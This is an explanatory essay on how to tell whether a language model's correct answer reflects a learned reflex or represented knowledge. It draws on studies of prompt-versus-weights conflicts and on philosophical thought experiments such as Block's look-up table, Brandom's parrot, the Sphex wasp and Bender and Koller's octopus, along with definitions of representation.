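# Distinguishing learned reflex from represented knowledge in language model outputs

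## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Language models answer many factual questions correctly, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what explains a correct answer. Training may have only linked a response to a particular wording, or the model may hold the information in a form it can use in other ways. Both can produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires observing how the model behaves in other circumstances or examining its internal workings.

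A parrot, a printed phrase list, a schoolteacher and a language model can all produce the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". The parrot can learn to say it whenever its owner holds up a French flag. If somebody tells all four that the capital has moved to Lyon, the parrot will keep saying Paris until its owner retrains it, and the phrase list will stay the same until somebody prints a new one. The teacher will probably ask where the news comes from. If the source is good, she will also conclude that the ministries must be moving and the classroom atlas is out of date, but that the Eiffel Tower is still in Paris. The language model will quite often answer "Lyon" in its next reply. That reply alone doesn't show whether the model would also get the ministries and the tower right, or whether a bad source would have had the same effect.

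A country's capital can change. In January 2026 the president of Equatorial Guinea moved the capital by decree from Malabo, on an island, to Ciudad de la Paz, on the mainland, according to *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026), an AFP report in the Daily Tribune. The World Bank's *Equatorial Guinea* page still lists Malabo as the capital in one sentence and Ciudad de la Paz as the official capital in the next. Training text from 2026 will therefore contain both answers, sometimes in the same paragraph.

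### Learned reflex and represented knowledge

An output is a *learned reflex* when training has tied it to a cue and it appears whenever the cue does, regardless of what else the system has information about. The parrot's sentence is an example. The word "reflex" covers more than inborn responses such as the knee jerk. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Yetman (2025) treats a reflex as an automatic pattern of stimulus and response that an organism may either acquire from experience or have from birth. Only acquired reflexes are at issue for language models, since a network produces gibberish before training.

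*Represented knowledge* is information held in an inner state that the system can use in many tasks, combine with other information and revise for good reason. The teacher's information about Paris fits this description. Yetman's own example of a representation is a map of Toronto, which helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. Someone who has memorized only the turns from Union Station to the Eaton Centre can make only that trip.

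Many cases fall between learned reflex and represented knowledge. A system might use a piece of information in five tasks but not in a sixth, or combine it well with other facts and then abandon it after one rude remark. It is therefore useful to ask how close a given model is to representing a given fact, and in which respects. The phrase list is at one extreme because it is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs paired with outputs. Some critics think that language models are enormous look-up tables.

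### How a language model works

The program first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds.

A language model computes the probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with connections between them. The *weights* are the stored numbers that set the strength of each connection. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one text to the next. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes from each text it processes.

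Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the process by following a single token through the network. The model turns the token into a long list of numbers, a first interpretation that takes no account of the surrounding words. Layer after layer then adds to this list. Attention layers bring in relevant information from earlier tokens, which is how "bank" comes out as a riverbank when "mud" and "fish" are nearby. Between them sit layers with the unlovely name of multi-layer perceptrons, which combine what has arrived and add associated information stored in the weights: the Golden Gate Bridge, say, brings in San Francisco. At the end the model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to one:

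probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program shows the network a stretch of real text, looks at the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty, the *loss*, equal to −ln *p*. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and then it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

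new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

It does this for all the weights at once, over and over, on different text.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an immense collection of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad information. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a purpose, such as examples of good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own outputs, and the training program changes the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is right. The models in chat products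 have normally been through all three stages.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) concludes from models' training in token prediction that if they have beliefs at all, those beliefs are about how tokens go together. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a model's training task is little evidence of how the model carries it out. They contrast two ways a model might produce "Michael Jordan is a basketball player". It might produce the sentence merely as a probable string of words, or because its network links something that stands for the man to something that stands for the sport.

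### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model's answer about Paris may draw on information stored in its weights during training or on information in the *prompt*, the text the model is currently processing, including the conversation so far. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds external memory, such as a database that the system searches, and identifies confusion between these stores as one source of the claim that models "just memorize" their training data. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) illustrates a conflict between the weights and the prompt with an example similar to the one above. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" draws on its weights, but if the prompt has just placed Paris in Italy and the model answers "Italy", it draws on the prompt.

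A conversation changes a model's prompt but usually not its weights. If a user tells a chatbot that the capital of France is Lyon, it may answer accordingly for the rest of that conversation. In a new conversation it will answer Paris again, unless the product has saved a note and copied it into the new prompt. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes agents (models set up to carry out tasks with software tools) whose weights seldom, if ever, change once they are in service. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that makes memory software, propose a store of written rules outside the model, which the agent searches when it needs them. Developers also update models in service by further fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

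When a model is told that France's capital has moved to Lyon and changes its answer within that conversation, it shows that it can use a sentence in its prompt. This doesn't show how the weights store the fact that Paris is the capital. If the model answers Paris again in the next conversation, that doesn't show a failure to revise, because the news is no longer anywhere in the system.

When a prompt contradicts what a language model learned in training, the model often follows the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single contradicting source in the prompt in 94 to 100 percent of cases. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on their weights when the prompt's claim is less believable. The same models continued to draw on both the prompt and their weights even when instructed to use only one.

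The largest of these comparisons had more mixed results. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial systems, with at most 32 billion weights. It used 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the true capital more often. But changing only the wording of the question could shift the share of true answers by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract says 80). The largest shift occurred in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B when the question began with "Of course". Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, gave the false capital 29 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time when a passage about plant cells separated the false statement from the question. In several other model families, unrelated prose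 often had the opposite effect.

A paragraph on plant cells gives a teacher no reason to change her mind about Warsaw. These results count against the idea that such models weigh a claim by the evidence for it, at least on prompts like these. But they are weaker evidence than they seem. A bare false statement followed by a question doesn't show whether the user wants a correction or wants the model to play along, and playing along is often sensible. Some of the smaller models also lacked the correct answer to begin with. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote certain books, with no false statement in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models got none right, so their agreement with a false author doesn't show that they abandoned a correct answer. Most of the models did have the correct answer for capitals, so the false statements there did compete with it.

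A different experiment keeps the fact constant and changes how the model gets it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on invented facts, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The original model's answers contained the right information for 91 percent of questions when the fact was in the prompt, and for 4 percent when it was not. The researchers then used fine-tuning to write facts into the weights. One condition repeated the same sentence in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it and drew a consequence from it.

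Their scoring distinguishes reciting a fact from using it. For example, a model might be asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A reply that the metal melts below −10 °C passes the lenient grade because it states the fact, but fails the strict grade because it doesn't answer the question. After training on the repeated sentence, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict scores. Training on varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points. Longer training on the one sentence did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

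The same model can learn the same sentence as something nearer to a reflex or nearer to knowledge, depending on how training presented it. This is the clearest reason to treat the distinction as a matter of degree and to assess it separately for each fact. Pretraining text mentions Paris as the capital of France in many different settings, which looks more like the varied examples than the drill. An obscure fact that appears only in a single, much-copied sentence may end up nearer to a reflex.

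### Representation, knowledge, understanding

The question "Does the model understand geography?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the model has a representation, meaning an inner state that carries information about, say, which city is a country's capital, and that affects behaviour because it carries that information. The second is whether this state works as knowledge or belief does, so that the model can reason with it and gives it up when the evidence goes against it. The third is whether the model understands anything, or is conscious.

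Whether a language model uses representations, whether it has knowledge and whether it is conscious are separate questions. Yetman argues that representations drive some of what language models do, but stays neutral on whether these amount to beliefs, knowledge or understanding. He adds that a representation need not be conscious. Standard examples in cognitive science, such as the brain's map of a familiar place or its analysis of a sentence's grammar, operate outside awareness. Evidence of a representation is therefore not evidence of experience, and doubts about machine experience do not show that a model works from a list of phrases.

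Vocabulary makes this worse. Beckmann and Queloz use "understanding" for the internal links a model forms between things it has learned to distinguish, though they insist that this is radically unlike human understanding. Much of what they describe would count as representation in the terms used above, and a reader who sees only the word "understanding" may think they are claiming more than they are. Experiments on behaviour and activations can make progress on questions about representation and knowledge. Questions about consciousness would require a theory of what makes any system conscious, but researchers don't need such a theory to find out how a model holds the fact about Paris.

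### Why the answer matters

Distinguishing reflex from knowledge helps predict how a model will behave in new situations. Suppose a pharmacy assistant built on a language model correctly answers that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. A patient's chart then lists the ibuprofen under a brand name, three pages away from the warfarin, and nobody has asked about interactions. We have some reason to expect a warning if the model holds the information in a usable form, even without testing every brand name, but no reason if the earlier answer was a reflex to a question in the usual form.

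Developers already face a general form of this problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions. One cause is that test questions sometimes appear in the training data, so a high score may reflect stored answers. The report also cites work in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell significantly when experimenters added irrelevant information.

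In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) directly tested how well "belief" predicts what a model does. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and judging which way a social science experiment came out. They asked each model about every case in 16 different ways, including requests for a probability, a yes-or-no decision and a bet at stated odds. They inferred the model's supposed degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For yes-or-no decisions, they required the log-odds of acting to be a linear function of the log-odds of the belief.

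For the most capable models, this one number ranked the held-out replies correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for weaker models. The gap widened when Smolin and Wilder tested predictions on a type of request, or a whole setting, that they had left out when fitting their statistical model. Accuracy stayed high for the strongest language models but dropped significantly for the weaker ones. Whether predictions hold up in new situations is close to what a pharmacist would want to know about the assistant.

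The test still measures coherence, on problems with only two possible answers. A model that judged every kidney patient by age alone would look just as coherent, and an observer could predict its replies just as well, including the harmful ones.

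## Thought experiments: the same words from different causes

For almost four centuries, philosophers have invented cases in which two systems behave alike but only one seems to know what it is doing. They disagree about what the other one lacks, and some of the cases are less clear than they look.

### Descartes and the machine that answers anything

In *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes asked how anyone could tell a human being from a machine that looked like one. He granted that such a machine could utter words in response to what someone did to it. For example, it might ask what the person wanted if it was touched in one place, or cry out in pain if it was touched in another. But he thought no machine could vary its words enough to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, which even a very dull person can do.

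Descartes argued that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each thing it does, while reason is one instrument that works on every occasion. No machine, he thought, could hold enough arrangements to handle all the situations of life. A system that does handle them must therefore have something it can reuse across situations. Descartes went on to conclude that human beings have an immaterial soul, but the test doesn't depend on that.

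Language models now do much of what Descartes thought machines could not. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that the models converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must tell which is which. A machine may be able to hold far more single-purpose arrangements than Descartes imagined, or its parts may be usable on many occasions, as he thought only reason was. Breadth of conversation is good evidence against a short list of phrases, but it can't by itself show whether a model has reusable machinery or an extremely long list.

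### The parrot that says "red"

A trainer can teach a parrot to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that reporting a colour takes more than a reliable response, and Robert Brandom, who built on his work in *Making It Explicit* (1994), used the parrot to show why. A child who has just learned the word also says "red" at the sight of a red ball, and the parrot may even make fewer mistakes. Unlike the parrot, the child can go on to conclude that the ball is coloured and that it isn't green. Brandom compares the parrot to a piece of iron, which reliably rusts in the damp, though nobody thinks the iron classifies its surroundings as wet. In his view, the parrot lacks the concept of red because it doesn't use the word to infer anything.

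But a trainer could teach the bird the missing responses, such as saying "coloured" after "red" and "no" when somebody asks whether the ball is green. Each addition might be one more reflex, and it is hard to say how many would amount to inferring. This difficulty is serious for a language model because its training text is full of red things that people also call coloured. The model's agreement that a red ball is coloured is therefore almost no evidence that it inferred this. A better question has an answer that training can't have supplied directly, for instance because it depends on a fact the questioner has just invented.

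Real parrots are also less simple than the imaginary one. Irene Pepperberg's *The Alex Studies* (1999) describes how her grey parrot Alex could name the colour, shape or material of the same object, depending on which she asked for. This falls well short of what the child does, but it requires more than associating a word with a sight.

### The wasp at her burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and brings it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside for what looks like an inspection, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that one wasp did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story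 to show that apparently thoughtful behaviour can be a chain of triggers, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for it.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original observations and found that the wasps' behavior was much less consistent than the story suggests. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also repeated the experiment with another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The popular biology book from which Wooldridge probably took the story also describes, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that broke out of the loop, but Wooldridge left that out.

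The most careful test Keijzer found is a 1985 study by Jane Brockmann. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen of the wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

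The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it was an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest. Some wasps in a related genus need to go inside to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the trip would have to learn a new way to get the prey in. Earlier experiments on that genus showed that a wasp looks after several nests at once, and that a single inspection of one nest determines how many caterpillars she brings there that day and even the next.

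A wasp can repeat a routine mechanically at the entrance and still carry information about the contents of a nest from one day to the next, so it makes little sense to call the whole animal a reflex machine or a knower. The same caution applies to a language model that gets one rewording of one question wrong. Fabre's method was still a good one, because he changed a single condition and checked whether the behaviour changed to suit it. Cognitive scientists were misled because they kept repeating his most striking result and dropped the others.

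### A conversation on tape

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that no such test could expose. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A very large team goes through all these conversations and keeps those in which one party replies sensibly throughout. To give the replies some character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. They record the result on tape.

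The machine only looks up recorded conversations. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It will have a sensible reply to anything the judge types, but any wit in the conversation comes from the programmers, and Block wrote that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

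Block was arguing against the behaviourist idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If his machine has that capacity but isn't intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its responses. Block did not say which process intelligence requires, and he accepted that Martians who behaved as we do could process information quite differently and still be intelligent. He wanted only to exclude one kind of process, which he illustrated with a chess player called Jones. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board, so his brilliant play is no evidence that he is good at chess.

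This is a problem for a purely behavioural test of knowledge. If someone tells Block's machine that the capital of France has moved to Lyon, it may well reply, "Where did you hear that?" If they then ask about the ministries and the Eiffel Tower, it will get both right, because the team foresaw that conversation too. The tape already contains the replies to any test that fits into the hour. But it contains no single item about the French capital that all these replies draw on. To make the machine treat Lyon as the capital from now on, someone would have to find and rewrite every conversation in which the capital matters.

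McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that we may dismiss even this machine. He objects to the idea that a team invents its replies. If cognitive science one day produced a program that works as a human mind does, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of all its possible replies, much as programmers already speed up software by storing results in advance. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the program, so if we credit the program with thoughts, we should credit the table with them too.

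Block partly answered this in a footnote, where he wrote that even a tape that came into existence by cosmic accident would be unintelligent, because the machine's processing is so elementary. He looks for thinking only in what happens when the question arrives, while McDermott looks for it in the table as a whole. I don't think anyone needs to settle this disagreement to classify the answers, because the finished machine retrieves each reply separately and combines nothing, however the table was filled.

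Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. That view would support relying on behavioural tests. But a judge would have trouble finding the fault within the hour, because the tape is built to have a sensible answer to whatever the judge types.

A year before Block's paper, Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese questions, the man follows the rules for matching and copying symbols, and the answers he passes out read like a native speaker's. Block describes a similar character, an English speaker who memorises replies in Chinese. Both hold that the right words are produced in these cases without anyone in the process understanding them.

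But Searle drew a much wider conclusion, that no program is enough for understanding. Critics commonly reply that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Block also thought that some systems run by a symbol-shuffling person would be intelligent. The Chinese Room's rule book might be a list of phrases, or it might contain a map of Paris and instructions for working out routes on it. Searle would give the same verdict on both, so his thought experiment doesn't help us tell a reflex from a representation.

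### How big would the table have to be?

Nobody could build Block's machine, and the reason bears directly on language models. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and count the possible strings of 20 tokens:

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93

That is about 10^94 strings. A very large model has roughly 10^12 weights. A complete table would need an entry for every string, or about 10^82 entries per weight. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and each extra token multiplies the number of strings by 50,000.

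Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only sentences that somebody might say. Block discussed this objection himself. He cited an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumed, by his own account arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. That is still a thousand sentences for every weight in the model, and a conversation of a hundred such sentences has (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possibilities. Block suggested cutting the vocabulary to Basic English, a simplified language of 850 words, but even that allows about 4 × 10^58 strings of 20 words.

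Block wasn't much troubled by the numbers, because his argument needs only a logically possible machine. They are a problem for a critic who thinks that an actual language model is a complete table of inputs and outputs, because the table would have to fit into the model's weights. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally Block's machine. They write that models reproduce some of their training text word for word, but have a limited capacity to memorise and also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data.

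The arithmetic rules out much less than it seems to, because it counts whole inputs and a table can ignore most of an input. Suppose a program looks only at the last sentence of a prompt. With a template for "What is the capital of ...?" and a list of about two hundred countries and their capitals, it can answer that question at the end of any conversation, however long. A table that fits on a few sheets of paper can therefore handle an astronomical number of conversations. But because the program ignores everything before the last sentence, it will still answer "Paris" when someone has explained earlier in the conversation that France's capital has moved to Lyon.

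Fragments also take little storage. With 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a model with 10^12 weights has 400 weights for each pair. The 125 trillion possible triples are too many to store this way, but most of them never occur in real text. A program that stores common fragments and joins them by probability can write sentences that nobody has written before, so novel wording doesn't prove that the program worked anything out. Block suspected that a fairly small set of stored conversations and some tricks might do as well as many human participants, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. He had in mind ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, which picked out key words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

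A table can also match inputs that are similar to its entries. Yetman describes a simple English-French translator that compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has stored "cat" with "chat" and "kitten" with "chaton". The new word "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator correctly outputs "chaton". Critics have proposed that language models work by approximate retrieval of this kind. Yetman replies that such retrieval still relies on representation, because the translator must compare the new word with something it has stored about the features of words.

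He is right that the translator represents something, but that something is spelling. "Kitchen" shares the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the same translator would turn the word "kitchen" into "kitten". A system can represent one feature and use it as a shortcut for another, which gives right answers as long as the two occur together. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who thinks that language models succeed mainly on inputs sufficiently similar to their training examples and do not generalise reliably beyond them. The size calculation does not address this sceptic's view. Experiments in which researchers control a model's training data are a better test of it.

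### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a learner that has only text. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It handles small talk well, but one day the other islander reports that an angry bear is coming at her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

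Bender and Koller concluded that a system which learns only from the form of language, meaning the text itself, cannot learn what the language means. The bear example was wrong as a prediction about behaviour, since current language models give sensible advice, having read far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would ever write to each other. A defender of the claim about meaning can still say that the models are passing on what people wrote. But the octopus's failure to give advice is a poor argument for that claim, because a person who had heard only the islanders' small talk might not know what to do either.

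Yetman quotes another claim from the same paper, that a model facing unfamiliar inputs "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This would follow only if memorising pairs were the only way to respond. An octopus might instead keep track of what each islander has, and work out from yesterday's messages that one of them must have run out of coconuts. It would then hold information that it could combine and update. Bender and Koller could still insist that it doesn't know what a coconut is, because whether the octopus understands meaning is a separate question from whether it responds by reflex.

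People sometimes reach the same conclusion just from the fact that language models are trained to predict text. Shanahan wrote, in a much-quoted sentence, that a bare-bones language model "does not really know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he complains that readers have taken the earlier paper as reductionist. He explains that, in the strict sense, a language model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer from the training objective that prediction is all a model does. "Predicts the next token" describes Block's tape, the clever octopus and a system with a detailed map of France equally well.

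### Reflexes that change with the task

A response can be both automatic and flexible, although most of these stories contrast the two. If somebody suddenly pushes your outstretched hand, the stretched muscle contracts within roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds, through a short pathway in the spinal cord. This is the ordinary stretch reflex, like the knee jerk. A second burst of muscle activity, the long-latency reflex, follows at around 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is still too early for a deliberate reaction. Yet its strength depends on what you are trying to do. It is larger if the experimenter has asked you to resist the push than if she has asked you to let your arm give way.

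Fast corrections to a movement also depend on its target. *Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by the neurologist Krakauer, includes an experiment in which people reach for either a small circle or a wide bar and a machine knocks the hand off course. The hand has to come back towards the circle to reach it, but it can reach the bar by carrying on to a different part of it. Krakauer places these "intelligent" reflexes between the stretch reflex and thinking. He also suggests that practice can turn deliberate reasoning into stored responses that a person retrieves quickly, without repeating the reasoning.

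Speed and retrieval are therefore poor signs of a learned reflex in the sense used here. The teacher who immediately says "Paris" still knows it, provided she can use the information in other ways when needed. The arm's adjustments cover a much narrower range than hers. They respond to the instruction and the target, but not to argument. They fall somewhere between reflex and knowledge, as one should expect if the difference is a matter of degree.

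### From possible machines to actual ones

A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what must be the case. If Block's machine is possible in principle, even if its tape would never fit into the universe, then sensible output does not logically guarantee any particular kind of process behind it. But because the example only has to be possible, it is not evidence about how an existing model works. We have no reason to think a look-up table produced a sentence just because one could have, just as the possibility of copying moves, as Jones does, doesn't show that a particular grandmaster is doing it.

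Behaviour can still show that some causes are much more likely than others, because an actual model has limited memory. Suppose a researcher invents a thousand new facts, which form 499,500 pairs, and asks questions that each require two of the facts together. A model that answers correctly whichever pairs she chooses can't be reading the answers from a stored list, because the facts did not exist when it was trained. It might still be using a shortcut that happens to work for her questions, so she would also have to vary their form or look inside the model to see what the answers depend on.

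## What makes an inner state a representation

Machine-learning researchers call almost any activations between a network's input and its output a "representation". In *Must Cognition Be Representational?* (2017), the philosopher William Ramsey complained that this makes the word empty. If anything that causally connects input to output counts, then finding a representation in a network shows only that something happens inside it.

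Every reflex depends on some inner state that connects the stimulus to the response, so a definition that counts all such states as representations would find one in every reflex. In the knee jerk, a signal through the spinal cord connects the doctor's tap to the kick. In a parrot that says a sentence about Paris when it sees the French flag, something in the brain connects the sight to the sentence. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey compared such states to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when somebody pulls the trigger, and its movement sets off the cartridge, but nobody thinks that the pin represents the trigger. A useful definition of representation should explain why it doesn't, which is harder than it looks.

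### Four conditions

Yetman quotes Ramsey's complaint and offers a stricter definition. An inner state R of a system S represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- *Information*: R carries information about z.
- *Exploitability*: S can use that information.
- *Behaviour*: using it enables S to behave robustly in matters that involve z.
- *Role*: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

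Information here means *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The *entropy* H(X) is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise at learning X for someone who already knows Y. In bits, H(X) is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible values of X, where p is the probability of each value.

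Suppose that half the prompts a model receives are about France and half are about Japan. Let X be the country. Its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. Let Y be a unit in the network that is on for 90 percent of the prompts about France and 10 percent of those about Japan. Someone who can see only this unit will guess the country correctly nine times out of ten, and the remaining uncertainty is

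H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The unit therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the country. A unit that came on equally often for both countries would carry none, and one that always distinguished them would carry the full bit.

Yetman's first condition requires only that the amount of information be greater than zero, although he expects it to be much higher in most real cases. This is easy to meet because most things correlate at least slightly with most other things. The unit in the example may also carry information about whether the prompt contains the letter F. The formula is also symmetrical, so the country carries 0.53 bits about the unit, but France doesn't represent a unit in a network. The other three conditions therefore have to rule out most cases where one thing carries information about another without representing it.

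Yetman explains the first two conditions with his map of Toronto. If he could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, its information about the streets would not be exploitable, because his use of the map would have nothing to do with what it shows. The third condition is robust behaviour, which stays appropriate when circumstances change. Yetman borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many different starting points. A purely physical explanation would be different for each route, but one explanation covers them all if it credits the squirrel with a representation of where things are.

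The fourth condition excludes information that makes no difference to behavior. For example, the Toronto map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Yetman concludes that the map does not represent the ink supply, because nothing he does when he navigates has anything to do with it.

This argument has a gap because Yetman presents his four conditions as jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary. A state that fails one of them might still be a representation for some other reason. To conclude that the map does not represent the ink, he needs the fourth condition to be necessary. He also needs this to answer Ramsey, who complained that nothing gets excluded.

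Treating the conditions as necessary still doesn't exclude the firing pin. Its position carries information about the trigger, the gun's mechanism uses that information, and the pin helps cause the shot. The firing is also robust, since a decent gun fires in the rain and at any angle.

### Can the state be wrong?

An obvious remedy is to require that a representation can be mistaken. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* includes this among three criteria for representation in language models. The criteria apply to the pattern of activations that a model produces across all the inputs of a task. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the model uses the information to perform the task, and if the activations for a particular input could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as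 building blocks that different theories of representation can share, not as a strict definition.

She includes the third criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of her invented examples, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT has some inner state that can stand for "verb" even when the word is a noun.

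Yetman leaves this criterion out. He argues that whether a representation is correct doesn't by itself explain why someone succeeds or fails. Someone who reads a perfect map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time. Someone whose map is right only about the highways will do very well as long as she stays on them. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue.

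These examples do show that a map's accuracy doesn't determine whether a journey succeeds, but Harding's criterion requires only that the state could be inaccurate. Yetman's own description of the highway map as mostly inaccurate assumes that maps can be. The point about knowledge has a similar answer. Knowledge can't be false while it is knowledge, but the inner state that holds it can remain after the fact changes. Before January 2026, a student who had learned that Malabo was the capital of Equatorial Guinea knew something true. If she missed the news of the move, the same state in her head is now a false belief.

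Whether a state can be wrong also depends on what "carrying information" means. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, information is always true, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A state that only carried information in his sense could never misrepresent. Mutual information allows for error because it is an average over many cases. The unit described above is informative about the country even though it activates for one in ten prompts about Japan.

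Harding's account suggests when those cases would be errors. A representation is incorrect if the rest of the system, using it in the usual way, treats the input as having a property it lacks. If later layers respond to the unit by producing facts about France, then the unit misrepresents Japan as France whenever it comes on for Japan. If no later layer uses the unit, it is only an imperfect indicator for an outside observer.

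Philosophers disagree about whether a system misrepresents the world when it works normally but the world has changed. Asked for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, a model whose training ended in 2025 will answer "Malabo" by the same process that gave the right answer before the capital moved. Harding notes that some theories would not call this misrepresentation, because nothing has gone wrong inside the system. Counting it as misrepresentation seems more useful for telling reflex from knowledge, because the interesting question is whether news of the move would correct the model's answer, which makes sense only if there is an error to correct.

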